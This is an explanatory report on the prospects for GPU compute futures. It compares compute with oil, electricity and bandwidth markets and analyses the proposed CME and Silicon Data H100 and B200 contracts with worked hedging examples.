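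Storage also affects today's price. If traders expect a shortage in three months, they buy oil now and store it. The spot price rises immediately, motorists use a little less, and more oil is left when the shortage comes. A GPU-hour, like a unit of electricity, has to be used when it is produced, so traders cannot store it. A trader who thinks the March price of GPU time is too high cannot buy hours in December and deliver them in March.

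### The day the price fell below zero

Full tanks can break the link for oil too. By April 2020 the pandemic had cut the demand for fuel, and unwanted crude was flowing into Cushing. The tanks there, which could hold a little under 80 million barrels, were about three-quarters full, and companies had already rented most of the remaining space.

Trading in the May contract was to end on 21 April. Anyone who still held it after that would have to collect 1,000 barrels per contract at Cushing, and many holders were financial traders with nowhere to store the oil. These traders had to sell, but almost nobody with storage wanted to buy. On 20 April the contract closed at minus $37.63 a barrel. At that price, selling one contract cost the holder $37,630.

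On the same day the June contract closed at $20.43. Anyone with an empty tank could have collected $37.63 for taking a barrel and sold it for June delivery at $20.43, earning $58 for a month's storage. The formula above still held in a sense, but the carrying cost had risen from less than a dollar to $58 because there was hardly any storage space left to rent.

Brent, which producers can load directly onto ships, closed above $25, so the low WTI price was partly due to local conditions in the inland town of Cushing. The Reserve Bank had warned eight years earlier that Cushing's limited storage was distorting its price. Crude passed $120 in 2022, as National Law Review's *From Zero to 100* (2022) describes. GPU rents are unlikely to go negative, because a cloud company can switch off machines it can't rent out.

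### What a futures market needs

Most new futures contracts fail. Bekkerman and Tejeda (2013), in *Revisiting the Determinants of Futures Contracts*, cite an estimate that fewer than a third reach a profitable volume within three years, and collect nine conditions for success from earlier research. Till and Variant have shorter lists. The CFTC has asked how compute compares with the commodities it already regulates on several of the same points. The table combines the lists and the CFTC's questions.

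| Condition | Why it matters | Raised by |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile price | Nobody pays for protection against a price that hardly moves | Bekkerman and Tejeda; Till; Variant |
| Large, active spot market | More money is at risk, and frequent trades give credible prices | Bekkerman and Tejeda |
| Standard grade | Traders can exchange one unit for another without inspecting it | Bekkerman and Tejeda; Variant; CFTC |
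| Many independent sellers | A dominant seller can set the price | Bekkerman and Tejeda; Variant; CFTC |
| Storage | Arbitrage ties the futures price to the spot price | Bekkerman and Tejeda; CFTC |
| Price reporting | Outsiders can check what the good costs | CFTC |
| Workable delivery | The futures price has to meet the spot price in the end | Till; Variant |
| No good substitute | Hedgers stay with a busy contract that already covers most of their risk | Bekkerman and Tejeda; Till; Variant |
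| Willing speculators | Hedgers' orders rarely match | Till |
| Tolerant government | Price controls or hostile rules can remove the need for a market | Till |

These lists explain failures better than they predict success. In 2010 CME launched futures on distillers' dried grains, an animal feed left over from making ethanol. Trading almost stopped within four months. Bekkerman and Tejeda found that the usual conditions would have predicted success, and they think the contract suffered because the related ethanol futures were barely trading.

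Compute clearly meets the condition of a volatile price, at least for now, but volatility can fade before a futures contract launches. American economists proposed futures on consumer prices in 1973, but regulatory delays held up the launch until 1985, by which time inflation had calmed down. Traders exchanged two contracts in all of 1987.

#### A standard grade

An H100-hour comes in many versions. Brett Harrison, whose company Architect Financial Technologies wants to open an exchange for compute futures, does not think this prevents a futures market. He told Markets Media (2026) that natural gas has 130 pricing points in the United States and one standard contract, and he argues that a hedge only has to remove enough risk to be worth its cost. In *Could Compute Become a Commodity?*, formvfunction draws the same lesson from crude oil and proposes defining a few deliverable grades and letting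 buyers and sellers negotiate the price difference for everything else.

The history of oil supports Harrison on this point. The harder problem is that chips go out of date. A blogger called MoonRunner wrote of Architect's plans that "a barrel is a barrel forever," whereas a new generation of chips replaces the benchmark about every 18 months. Oil benchmarks such as Tapis and Brent wear out too, but over decades, and the replacement is a similar oil. By contrast, the newer B200 chip rented for more than three times as much as the H100 in November.

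Letting sellers deliver any of several chips under one contract would not solve this. Kansas City's wheat futures mainly served millers of hard winter wheat, but sellers could also deliver soft red wheat. In 1953 soft wheat became cheap, which gave sellers an incentive to deliver it, and the futures price began to follow the price of soft wheat. The millers left the market, and open contracts fell from 30 million bushels in July to 10 million in November. The price of a GPU contract that let sellers choose the chip would likewise follow the cheapest one.

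#### Many sellers

Variant judges that compute fails this test. It estimates that the four largest hyperscalers control about 69% of the supply of H100s, and notes that oil futures trading grew rapidly only after the Seven Sisters had weakened. Saudi Aramco, the largest oil company, produced about 12% of the world's crude in 2010, and more than 15 companies produced Brent.

The 69% overstates the problem because it includes hours that the hyperscalers use themselves and never offer for rent. Oil futures have also coexisted with OPEC's production quotas for more than 40 years. Still, the hyperscalers resemble the Seven Sisters in the ways that matter for a spot market, since they use much of their own output, post prices that seldom change and negotiate other prices privately. Expropriation and a British tax rule broke up that arrangement in oil. In compute, the only similar pressure in prospect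 is the growth of the neoclouds, which is less drastic.

#### Storage

Compute cannot be stored at all, but storage may not be essential to a futures market. Till calls the live cattle futures of the 1960s the first on a good that cannot be stored, and by 1980 they were the busiest contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Compute would still lack the ceiling that storage puts on futures prices and the stocks that help in a shortage.

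#### Price reporting

Ty Greenberg of the compliance firm Caffrey.AI, whom Kutler quotes, objects that nobody has to report compute deals, so there is no public data from which to build an index. Most physical crude deals don't have to be reported either, and Platts and Argus assess crude prices using information that traders volunteer.

WTI futures settle by delivery of actual barrels, so NYMEX could launch them without relying on a published price. Agencies that publish a WTI spot price now take it from the futures market. Brent futures normally settle in cash, but their settlement price could be calculated from an existing trade in physical cargoes. If the first compute contracts settle in cash, as the CFTC expects, they will need a reliable published index from the first day.

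#### Hedgers on both sides

An oil producer fears a fall in the price and a refiner fears a rise, so each can take the other side of the same futures contract. Neoclouds and AI laboratories have similarly opposed interests, but they often have less need for futures because their long rental contracts fix the price. A refiner with a one-year oil contract typically pays the current Brent price each month, so both it and its supplier have a risk to hedge. A laboratory that rents GPUs for three years at a fixed rate has already hedged, and so has its cloud company. Demand for compute futures would grow quickly if long rentals had floating rates, for example a published index plus 20 cents an hour.

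Hedgers don't have to dominate the market. In 2000, producers held only 1% of the outstanding NYMEX crude contracts and refiners 9%, while oil trading firms held 40%. But speculators must be willing to trade, and Till reports an old finding by the economist Roger Gray that is a bad sign for compute. Speculators liked goods whose price depended on an uncertain supply, such as grain, where a farmer knows little more than they do about the next harvest, but avoided goods where the main uncertainty was demand and a few big buyers knew the most about it. When coding agents pushed up GPU rents in early 2026, the companies that run those agents would have seen the increase coming first.

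### How large the market could be

Harrison has also estimated the size of a compute futures market, using the ratio of a commodity's annual derivatives trading to its annual production. In a July 2026 post, he put this ratio at 2.5 for American electricity, 26 for crude oil, 29 for aluminium, 34 for soybeans, 56 for copper and 86,014 for gold. He expects the ratio for compute to fall between those for electricity and oil. From this and his forecast that capital spending on compute will reach $2 trillion a year by 2030, he estimates roughly $10 trillion of trading a year.

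The ratios are not very reliable. Harrison told Markets Media that crude trades at 15 to 18 times production, well below his own figure of 26. The Reserve Bank's figures for 2011 give about 12 for oil and 67 for gold, so the 86,014 must have been counted some other way. Capital spending is also the wrong starting point, because it measures what companies pay for equipment that lasts for years, whereas the oil ratio starts from the value of what is produced.

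Harrison's list also leaves out commodities that hardly trade on exchanges. In 2011 the world produced $1.2 trillion of coal, almost seven times the value of the copper it produced, but exchange trading in coal came to only $40 billion, a ratio of 0.03 to production. The ratio for iron ore was about the same. The CFTC cites a range of $430 billion to $1.3 trillion for the annual value of compute. Applying coal's ratio to the low end would give $14 billion of annual trading, and applying Harrison's ratio for oil to the high end would give $34 trillion. These ratios measure how heavily people trade a commodity once its futures have caught on, not whether futures on a new commodity will catch on.

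Turnover is also a poor measure of how much protection a market provides, because speculators can buy and sell the same contract many times in a day. Open interest, the value of the contracts that traders hold at a given moment, is a better measure. In 2011 it averaged $288 billion for oil, about a month of world production, and $3 billion for coal, less than a day's production.

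## Electricity, bandwidth and cloud capacity: goods that cannot be stored

When a GPU stands idle for an hour, its owner loses that hour's rent for good. Unsold electricity, bandwidth and ordinary cloud capacity are lost in the same way, and traders have tried to build futures markets for all three. In its request for comment, the CFTC asks whether compute can be stored and cites electricity as a commodity that people cannot buy in bulk and keep for later.

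Compute is a little more flexible than electricity. A laboratory can run a training job on Sunday instead of Monday, but GPU time left unused on Sunday cannot be saved to answer a chatbot's questions on Monday. Producers of goods that cannot be stored keep spare capacity instead of stocks. A power company may own a plant that runs only on the hottest afternoons. A cloud company could also hold GPUs in reserve, but the GPUs lose value as better chips arrive.

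### The first electricity futures

*Mutual Funds and Commodity Pools for GPU-Backed Assets* (2026) likens GPUs to electricity in the 1990s, when companies began trading power that utilities had previously produced for their own customers. The comparison should worry the exchanges, because the first American electricity futures failed.

NYMEX, which had launched crude futures in 1983, opened trading in electricity futures on 29 March 1996, according to *Is there a future for electricity futures?*. The delivery points were the California-Oregon border and the Palo Verde switchyard in Arizona. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CFTC Approves NYMEX Futures Contracts* (1996) reports that the seller of one contract had to supply 736 megawatt-hours over a month, at a steady 2 megawatts during the 16 busiest hours of the day. The first day's price for June delivery at the border was $8.33 per megawatt-hour,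 which made one contract worth about $6,100.

The launch went reasonably well. Traders exchanged 928 of the border contracts on the first day, about half as many as crude oil futures had on theirs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electricity Futures Trading Opens With Roar* (1996). In 1998 a power marketers' association predicted that trading would eventually exceed a trillion dollars. NYMEX added more delivery points and cut the contract size to 432 megawatt-hours. But trading collapsed in the last months of 2000, and in February 2002 NYMEX decided to withdraw all its electricity futures. Exchanges in Chicago and Minneapolis also suspended theirs.

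Location was a large part of the problem. The eastern, western and Texan grids had almost no connections with one another, and the lines within each were often full. In June 1998 an Ohio utility reportedly lost $50 million buying replacement power when several of its power stations broke down during a price surge. A contract for delivery in Arizona would not have protected it. The contracts also specified steady delivery over a whole month, which suited utilities poorly because their worst losses came in a few hot hours.

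Many utilities had little reason to hedge anyway, because state regulators let them recover reasonable costs from their customers. A NYMEX heavy fuel oil contract launched in 1978 had already failed for the same reason, since utilities bought most of that oil and could pass on higher prices automatically. A model developer that charges by the token can also pass on higher GPU rents, but only as far as competition allows.

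There was also no good spot price to trade against. *Prospects for Derivatives in Energy Industries* says the lack of timely and reliable price data made local hedges hard and expensive to supply.

### What later contracts did differently

Grid operators solved most of the price problem. PJM, for example, which runs the grid in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and neighbouring areas, collects offers from generators and calculates an hourly price for each point on its network. In 2003 NYMEX returned with futures that settled in cash against the monthly average of PJM's prices.

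Suppose a retailer buys a July contract for 1 megawatt for the month's roughly 350 peak hours, at $50 per megawatt-hour. If the operator's price averages $64, the retailer receives $14 × 350, or about $4,900, and buys its actual electricity through the operator as usual. Nobody has to deliver power to a particular switchyard, so an exchange can offer contracts for many places. Nodal Exchange, which specialises in such contracts, lists hundreds.

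Electricity futures then grew quickly, which shows that a good can support a busy futures market without being storable. Trading on the European Energy Exchange rose from 119 terawatt-hours in 2002 to 1,264 in 2013 (Van Koten, 2016, *Forward Premia in Electricity Markets with Fixed and Flexible Retail Rates*). By 2017 Europeans traded about four times as much electricity as they consumed, and nearly eight times as much in Germany and the Nordic countries (Yuan and Peña, 2019, *Equilibrium Forward Premium and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Markets*).

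The GPU contracts now awaiting approval copy the monthly average and cash settlement of electricity futures. Nodal wants to list one based on rental prices compiled by the start-up Compute Desk, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). It was still seeking approval in mid-November, according to *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026). GPU rental has no equivalent of a grid operator. PJM knows the price of electricity because the electricity passes through its market, whereas a GPU price publisher has to persuade cloud companies and their customers to share their deals.

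### California, 2000 and 2001

A market with an official spot price can still fail badly. In the late 1990s California had its big utilities sell many of their power stations and buy electricity day by day through a new exchange. Regulators let them buy little in advance and froze most customers' rates. The average price on the exchange rose from about $30 per megawatt-hour in December 1999 to about $377 a year later. Pacific Gas and Electric, which could not pass the increase on, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

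Dry weather, expensive natural gas and a shortage of new power stations explain part of the rise. Traders made it worse, including those at Enron, the Texan energy company that dominated the trading of American gas and electricity. In a scheme they named "Death Star", Enron's traders scheduled power in a circle through California, collected a payment for relieving congested lines, and delivered no power. In "Ricochet", they bought power in California, where a price cap applied, moved it out of the state on paper and sold it back as an import at a higher price.

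Some generators also held power back. This works particularly well without storage, because nobody has stocks to release when the price jumps. Suppose a company can produce 1,000 megawatts and the price is $100 per megawatt-hour, so it takes in $100,000 an hour. If it switches off 200 megawatts and the price triples, it sells 800 megawatts at $300 and takes in $240,000 an hour.

Forward contracts weaken that incentive. If the same company has already sold 700 megawatts at $100, it earns $70,000 an hour from those whatever the spot price. At full output, the other 300 megawatts bring in $30,000. If it holds back 200, it can sell only 100 at $300, which also brings in $30,000, so its only gain is the saving on fuel. Yuan and Peña describe earlier models in which retailers buy forwards partly to weaken this incentive, even at prices above the spot price they expect. California's utilities had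 bought too little in advance to benefit. The long private contracts that make a public GPU price hard to find also give cloud companies less to gain from pushing up the spot price.

Traders also interfered with published prices. The publishers of natural gas indices relied on informal polls, and nobody checked the answers except against one another. In December 2002 the energy company Dynegy agreed to pay $5 million to settle CFTC charges that it had reported false gas trades.

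### Forward prices without storage

When the oil futures price rises too far above the spot price, anyone who can rent a tank can profit by buying oil, storing it and selling futures. Nobody can do this with electricity, so its forward price has to be set another way. *Equilibrium Pricing and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Forward Markets* (Bessembinder and Lemmon, 2002) derives that price from the risks that producers and retailers want to hedge.

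In their model, producers have costs that rise ever faster as they switch on their more expensive plants. Retailers buy power at the wholesale price and sell it to customers at a fixed rate. Both groups dislike risk, and there are no speculators. The forward price settles where producers want to sell as much in advance as retailers want to buy. It is approximately

*F* = E[*S*] + *b*₁ × Var[*S*] + *b*₂ × Skew[*S*], with *b*₁ < 0 and *b*₂ > 0.

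Here *F* is the forward price and E[*S*] is the spot price people expect on average. Var[*S*], the variance, is the average squared distance from that expected price. Skew[*S*] is the average cubed distance, which is large when the price occasionally rises far above its usual level. The forward price is the expected spot price, minus an amount for ordinary variation, plus an amount for the risk of spikes. The difference between *F* and E[*S*] is the risk premium.

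Two hypothetical markets both have an expected spot price of $50. In the first, the price is equally likely to be $20 or $80. In the second, it has a 90% chance of being $40 and a 10% chance of spiking to $140. The variance is 900 in both, but the skew is 0 in the first and 72,000 in the second. With invented coefficients of −0.002 on variance (*b*₁) and 0.00005 on skew (*b*₂), the forward price is $48.20 in the first market and $51.80 in the second. Neither equals the expected spot price.

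The variance term is negative because a retailer can earn more when the wholesale price is moderately high. Suppose it charges customers $60 per megawatt-hour. On a mild day it buys 100 megawatt-hours at $30 and earns $3,000. On a warm day it buys 130 at $35 and earns $3,250, because the extra sales outweigh the higher cost. The retailer's risk is a run of mild days, which it can insure against by selling forwards, since these pay out when the price falls. This selling pushes the forward price down.

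On a very hot day, the retailer has to supply 150 megawatt-hours that cost $200 each, and it loses $21,000. Retailers buy in advance to avoid such losses, which pushes the forward price up.

In *Equilibrium forward risk premiums in electricity markets*, Ullrich modelled a market in which power stations can run out of capacity. He found that variance lowers the forward premium when the expected spot price is below the retail price and raises it when the expected spot price is above the retail price.

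#### How well the formula predicts

Van Koten lists 16 studies that tested the effects of variance and skew on real prices. Six supported both predictions, four supported them partly and six did not support them. In the British market, both effects had the opposite sign to that predicted. Such tests are difficult because expected spot prices can't be observed.

Van Koten also tested the model on artificial prices generated from its own equations, with 10 million random draws for each combination of average demand and variability. Even with these prices, he could reproduce the effects of variance and skew only when retail rates adjusted to future conditions, not when they were fixed. The predictions about demand were better supported, as the premium rose with average demand in both the simulations and the real markets.

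More evidence supports the broader claim that a sizeable premium exists and changes over time. Jacobs et al. (2017) found that the premium in electricity futures varied strongly, and *The Price of Power* describes it as quantitatively very important in a still-immature wholesale market. Yuan and Peña cite work on PJM showing that forward prices for July and August were well above the spot prices that followed.

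### Enron's market in bandwidth

In 1999 Enron set out to trade bandwidth, the capacity of telecoms lines, as it already traded gas and electricity. An unused second on a fibre-optic line is lost, as is an unused GPU-hour. Enron completed its first bandwidth trade that December, with the network operator Global Crossing. The standard unit was one month's use of a 45-megabit-per-second circuit between two cities, in this case New York and Los Angeles.

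To standardise bandwidth trading, Enron set up "pooling points", sites in large cities where different companies' networks could connect, so that a buyer could receive capacity from any seller. Its contract fixed the quality of the line and made the seller pay if the line failed. Enron also quoted prices at which it would buy or sell, and was the buyer or seller in most trades.

Bandwidth trading still stayed thin, with a few hundred deals in 2000. The large telephone companies had little interest in turning their product into a commodity and mostly sold capacity through long-term private contracts, as the hyperscalers do now. Connecting a customer to a pooling point could take weeks, too slow for anyone who needed capacity the next day.

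Bandwidth prices also only fell, because companies had laid far more fibre than they needed and new equipment kept increasing the amount of data each strand could carry. A customer who expects a much lower price next year has no reason to lock in today's. Network owners wanted protection from falling prices, but hardly anyone would take the other side except at a very low price.

There were so few outside trades that nobody could easily check Enron's valuations. In June 2000 it sold unused fibre for $100 million to a partnership run by its finance chief and booked a profit of $67 million. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and the bandwidth market lost its main buyer and seller.

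GPU rental had some of the same features in 2024, when rents were falling and most people expected them to keep falling. A shortage has since given renters reason to fear rising rents. If supply overtakes demand again, many cloud companies may want to sell futures while few AI laboratories want to buy them.

### The Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange

The closest precedent for a compute exchange is the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, which a group of German technologists and operators of financial trading platforms launched in 2014. Companies could use it to buy and sell spare cloud capacity, and the founders hoped that futures and options would follow. According to The Economist (2026), the exchange's chief executive, Randolf Roth, said that central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers, proved too difficult to standardise, and that connecting different kinds of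 cloud capacity cost too much. The exchange closed in 2016 without launching any futures.

Cloud companies sell CPU time as "virtual CPUs", each of which may be a whole processor core on a new chip or half a core on an old one. Memory, storage and network speed also differ. A buyer who found cheaper capacity on the exchange still had to move its software there, which was costly if, for example, the software depended on Amazon's databases. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also cutting their list prices at the time, so most customers had little reason to hedge.

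GPUs are easier to standardise because Nvidia makes most of them and a B200 is the same chip in every data centre, but the service around the chip still varies. Silicon Data, the price publisher working with CME, found that the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs can differ by as much as 38%, according to Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy*. If one machine does 38% less work than another, paying $3.00 an hour for it is like paying $4.84 an hour for the faster one.

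Researchers have also studied whether a broker could replace the exchange. *TokenBank* (2026) describes a model by Rogers and Cliff in which a broker reserves cloud capacity long-term at a discount and rents it out for shorter periods. Cartlidge and Clamp corrected the model's accounting for reservations and let customers choose other ways of buying capacity. Under the conditions they studied, the broker no longer made a profit.

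The same trade is the closest thing GPUs have to storage. Suppose a one-year reservation costs $2.35 per GPU-hour and futures for the next 12 months average $2.60. A broker could reserve a GPU, sell the futures and rent the GPU out by the hour. If it keeps the GPU busy all year, it earns 25 cents an hour, or $2,190. But if rents average $2.60 and the GPU is empty a tenth of the time, the broker takes in $2.34 per reserved hour, a small loss. Brokers can therefore keep futures prices roughly in line with reservation prices, but the link is looser than the one oil tanks provide.

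### The GPU forward curve

A forward curve shows the prices agreed today for successive future months. When later prices are higher than the spot price, the market is in contango, the opposite of backwardation. The cost of storage limits how steep a contango can get for oil, but there is no such limit for a good that cannot be stored. The price of August electricity can be far higher than April's because nobody can save April's power for the summer.

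Two companies have published forward curves for GPU rents. Silicon Data released one in April 2026 and called it the first standardised view of future GPU prices, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026). Kalshi, a prediction market, followed on 14 July, according to *The Basis of Intelligence* by the law firm Cahill. Kalshi's curves cover the B200, the H200 and the older A100, Trading Technologies reports. Both companies' curves are based on far less trading than an oil curve. Cahill notes that compute is becoming a financial product before it is fully standardised.

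John Arnold, who made his fortune trading energy and now sits on Meta's board, thinks compute is backwardated. Meta is still buying as much of it as it can. MBI Deep Dives explains this with the convenience yield, the benefit of having a good now rather than later. Suppose a GPU rents for $3.00 an hour today and will rent for $2.20 next year. Meta would save 80 cents an hour by waiting, but it may lose more than that if competitors attract its users in the meantime.

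We can't tell from backwardation whether the forward price contains a positive risk premium. If the rent is $3.00 today, most people expect $2.20 in a year, and the one-year forward costs $2.50, then the curve is backwardated but buyers are still paying 30 cents for protection. Anyone who reads $2.50 as a forecast will overestimate next year's rent.

#### Applying the electricity model to GPUs

A cloud company resembles Bessembinder and Lemmon's producer, and a model developer resembles their retailer, especially if it sells flat monthly subscriptions and has to rent more GPUs when its users become more active. The running cost of a GPU is low and hardly changes until every GPU is busy. After that, more demand can only raise the rent. This pattern is closer to Ullrich's power stations with limited capacity. It suggests that GPU rents have a long upper tail in a shortage, when developers would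 pay extra for forwards.

In a glut, neoclouds that have borrowed to buy their chips might accept less than the expected rent because they need steady income. So the premium is likely to change sign as the market moves between shortage and glut. Van Koten's results also suggest that the formula will work better once developers charge by the token and can adjust their prices.

Federico Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), which the CFTC quotes at length, cites Bessembinder and Lemmon's paper. Bandi observes that compute lies between the companies that build data centres and those that make models, so its price reflects both the supply costs of chips, energy and data centres and the demand created by how useful AI applications are and how many people adopt them. In his view, compute futures would let markets "aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy".

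Price alone can't separate demand from supply, since rents may rise because AI has become more useful or because memory chips have become more expensive. CFA UK suggests comparing GPU forwards with the price of tokens. If tokens get cheaper while GPU forwards hold steady, the lower prices are probably attracting enough new use to keep compute scarce. If both fall sharply, demand may be weaker than data centre builders hoped. The unknown risk premium complicates this comparison, because forwards can fall when buyers become less nervous, even if expectations don't change.

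#### What newer chips do to the curve

A megawatt-hour in 2029 will be the same good as one today, but an hour on a B200 will be worth less if much better chips are available. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) builds this into a formula. Leaving aside the risk that the cloud company fails to deliver, the forward price for an hour on a given chip in *T* years is

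*F* = *S* × e^((*r* + *u* − *q* − *η*) × *T*),

where *S* is the spot price, *r* the interest rate, *u* the cost of reselling a reservation, *q* the convenience yield and *η* the yearly rate at which newer chips reduce the value of the old one. The framework treats the first three as roughly cancelling out, so only *η* matters. It sets *η* at 0.25 for the first two and a half years after a successor appears and at 0.20 for the following two years.

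The B200's successor began shipping in August 2026. From the late-November price of $9.52, the formula gives about $7.41 for a year ahead, $5.77 for two years and $4.67 for three. The curve is backwardated even if nobody expects the shortage to end. The formula looks like the one for a storable good, but no trade forces market prices to match it. The framework also adds no charge for risks that traders cannot hedge, and its text describes this as a convention. Bessembinder and Lemmon's model centers on that charge.

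The H100 is a reason not to take these numbers literally. Its rent rose in early 2026 although the newer B200 was already on the market, and the framework attributes much of the earlier fall to oversupply rather than to better chips. Xing warns that with a new generation every 18 to 24 months, the chip behind a 12-month contract could be obsolete by delivery, but this has not happened to the H100. Stephen Balaban of the neocloud Lambda, whom MBI Deep Dives quotes, says his company still runs GPUs it has fully written off in its accounts.

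Scarcity probably explains the difference. Suppose a new chip rents for $15 an hour and does five times as much work as a B200. Nobody who can get the new chip will pay more than $3 an hour for the B200, but while the new chips are sold out, other customers will pay much more than that. Prices at the far end of the curve therefore depend largely on when traders expect Nvidia and its suppliers to catch up with demand.

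Futures on a single chip also provide an incomplete hedge over several years. A laboratory that wants to fix its costs for 2029 will probably be using a chip that Nvidia has not released yet. B200 futures would protect it only to the extent that the two chips' rental prices move together.

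## The CME and Silicon Data futures on GPU rental prices

CME Group announced on 12 May 2026 that it would launch compute futures with Silicon Data, which publishes GPU rental prices. On 11 August it published the terms and set 5 October as the first day of trading. In September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days to 9 November because the contracts raised "novel or complex" questions, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). In mid-November the launch was still listed on CME's website as "later this year".

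CME and Silicon Data originally planned to convert different chips into a standardised unit equal to one H100 running for an hour, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*. The August contracts drop this conversion and price the H100 and the B200 separately. That was probably wise, because the study's H100 equivalents varied depending on whether they were based on manufacturers' data sheets or measured performance, by about 10% for Nvidia's H200 and by 74% for AMD's MI300X. The ratio between chips' rents also changes, and the B200's premium over the H100 seems to have grown during the autumn.

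### The contract terms

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the same terms for both chips. The futures will trade on NYMEX.

| Term | Specification | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 730 GPU-hours | One GPU running for a month |
| Price | Dollars and cents per GPU-hour | At $2.40, one contract is worth $1,752 |
| Smallest price change | 1 cent | $7.30 per contract |
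| Months available | 36 in a row | Traders can fix a price up to three years ahead |
| Last trading day | Last business day of the contract month | Trading continues during the month that the contract covers |
| Settlement | Financial | The losing side pays cash and nobody hands over GPUs |
| Private "block" trades | At least 5 contracts, reported within 15 minutes | Two parties can agree a price privately and have CME clear the trade |
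| Fee for trading on screen | $3.65 for members, $5.50 for others | Half to three-quarters of a cent per GPU-hour |

An average month has 730 hours (365 days ÷ 12 × 24). Because actual months are longer or shorter, a company that wants to cover 1,000 GPUs exactly needs about 1,019 contracts in October and 921 in a 28-day February.

The contracts are small. At late-November rents, one H100 contract is worth about $2,150 and one B200 contract about $6,950, while a crude contract at $70 a barrel is worth $70,000. A start-up that rents a single server of eight GPUs can therefore hedge its costs quite precisely. The minimum for block trades is also low, at five GPUs for a month, so almost any commercial user could arrange its hedge privately rather than on the open market. Private deals suit an industry used to negotiating, but other traders could not compete for them and would learn the prices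 only afterward.

Three years of monthly contracts roughly match the longest ordinary reservations but do not cover the four- and five-year deals that AI laboratories sign. A laboratory hedging the rent on 24,000 GPUs would need 24,000 contracts for each month, or 864,000 over three years. In most futures markets, trading volume is much lower in the distant months, so an order that size is unlikely to be filled at the quoted prices.

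CME's notice leaves the calculation of the final price to two chapters of the NYMEX rulebook. The index is daily, and a contract that trades until the end of the month it covers would normally settle against the month's average, as PJM electricity futures do. Whether it settles against the average or the last day's price matters to anyone who rents GPUs by the hour. Suppose the index is $2.20 for 20 days and $1.60 for the last 10. The average is $2.00, close to the hourly rent a neocloud would have earned over the month. If the contract settled at the last day's $1.60, a neocloud that had sold futures as a hedge would gain far more on them than it had lost in rent.

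According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, both indices track on-demand rents at neoclouds and exclude those at hyperscalers. Yet CME Group (2026) names hyperscalers among the companies that could use the futures to lock in their costs. Hyperscalers could do this for capacity they rent from neoclouds, though they tend to rent it on long contracts rather than by the hour.

### A neocloud sells a month of rent

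The numbers in this example are invented. A neocloud rents out 1,000 H100s at $2.40 per GPU-hour. It fears that rental prices will fall, so it sells 1,000 futures contracts at the same price for a month later in the year. The contracts cover 730,000 GPU-hours, and the neocloud hopes to take in $1,752,000.

By that month rents have fallen, and the index settles at $2.00. The futures pay the neocloud 40 cents on each of the 730,000 hours, or $292,000. But the rent it charges has fallen further than the index, to $1.85, so its customers pay $1,350,500. In total it receives $1,642,500, or $2.25 per GPU-hour.

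The neocloud has missed its target by $109,500 because of basis risk: the 15-cent gap between its own rent and the index applies to all 730,000 hours. Without the hedge, it would have fallen short by $401,500. A company that is not a CME member would pay $6,850 in exchange fees to trade and settle the 1,000 contracts, about one-sixteenth of the shortfall caused by the gap.

The neocloud would have done better with more contracts. Its rent fell by 55 cents while the index fell by only 40, so 1,375 contracts would have made up the whole loss. Nobody knows the right number in advance, but a company can estimate it from past prices. The number of contracts per GPU that leaves its income steadiest is

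*h* = *ρ* × *σ*<sub>P</sub> / *σ*<sub>F</sub>,

where *σ*<sub>P</sub> and *σ*<sub>F</sub> measure how much its own rent and the futures price typically change, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The correlation is 1 if the two always move in step and 0 if they are unrelated. Even at the best ratio, the hedge removes only a share *ρ*² of the variance. With a correlation of 0.8, the remaining swings in income are still 60% as large as without a hedge.

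Companies have little history to estimate these numbers from. Silicon Data launched its B200 index only in December 2025, as Kutler reports, and B200 rents have mostly risen since then. A ratio calculated from prices during a shortage may be wrong in a glut, when a neocloud most needs protection.

The neocloud also needs cash for margin payments. If the futures price had risen to $3.00 before it fell, the neocloud would have had to pay $438,000 in margin.

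The futures also don't protect against income lost when GPUs go unrented. If customers rent the 1,000 GPUs for only 80% of the month, the neocloud collects $1,080,400 in rent and $292,000 from its futures, or $1.88 per available GPU-hour. Rents usually fall because there are more GPUs than customers need, so low prices and unrented GPUs are likely to occur together.

### An AI developer buys the same month

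Now suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s by the hour from the neocloud and buys 1,000 contracts at $2.40. It pays $1,350,500 in rent and loses $292,000 on its futures, so each GPU costs it $2.25 an hour. That is 15 cents less than it had planned to pay, the same 15 cents that the neocloud lost.

A developer loses from basis risk when its own rent rises by more than the index. Suppose the index settles at $2.80 but the developer's supplier charges $3.05. The rent comes to $2,226,500 and the futures pay $292,000, so the developer's net cost is $2.65 an hour, or $182,500 over budget in total. Without the futures, it would have been $474,500 over.

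In a severe shortage, the developer may have no rent to hedge because it can't find any GPUs. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out completely. A developer that couldn't find GPUs then would have collected money from its futures, but it would have needed a contract with physical delivery to get the GPUs themselves.

### Why a company's rent differs from the index

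Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns that a hedge can fail to protect a customer if its index does not track the capacity the customer uses. Prices for even one chip vary widely between providers. On 25 November 2026, list prices for an on-demand H100 ran from $1.99 an hour at the cheapest provider with stock to $6.16 at CoreWeave, with a median of $4.00 across 45 providers, according to Morph (2026), an AI company that compiles such prices. The consultancy IntuitionLabs puts Google Cloud's list price at about $11.06.

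The futures can work as a hedge despite a wide range of prices, as long as a company's own rent and the index change by similar amounts. Lambda's cheaper H100 rose 50 cents between August and November, from $3.29 to $3.79, while the median in Morph's figures rose about 58 cents over roughly the same period. A Lambda customer who had hedged against that median would have come out about 8 cents ahead, a good result for a hedge. Other pairs of prices have moved much further apart.

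#### Chip generation and version

CME's contracts cover two chips, and many customers rent others. EconoTimes reported that in late November the B200's rental price rose 4.7% while the price of the B300, an improved version from the same Blackwell generation, fell 5.7%. A neocloud that rented out B300s and had sold B200 futures would have earned less from its rentals and lost money on the futures.

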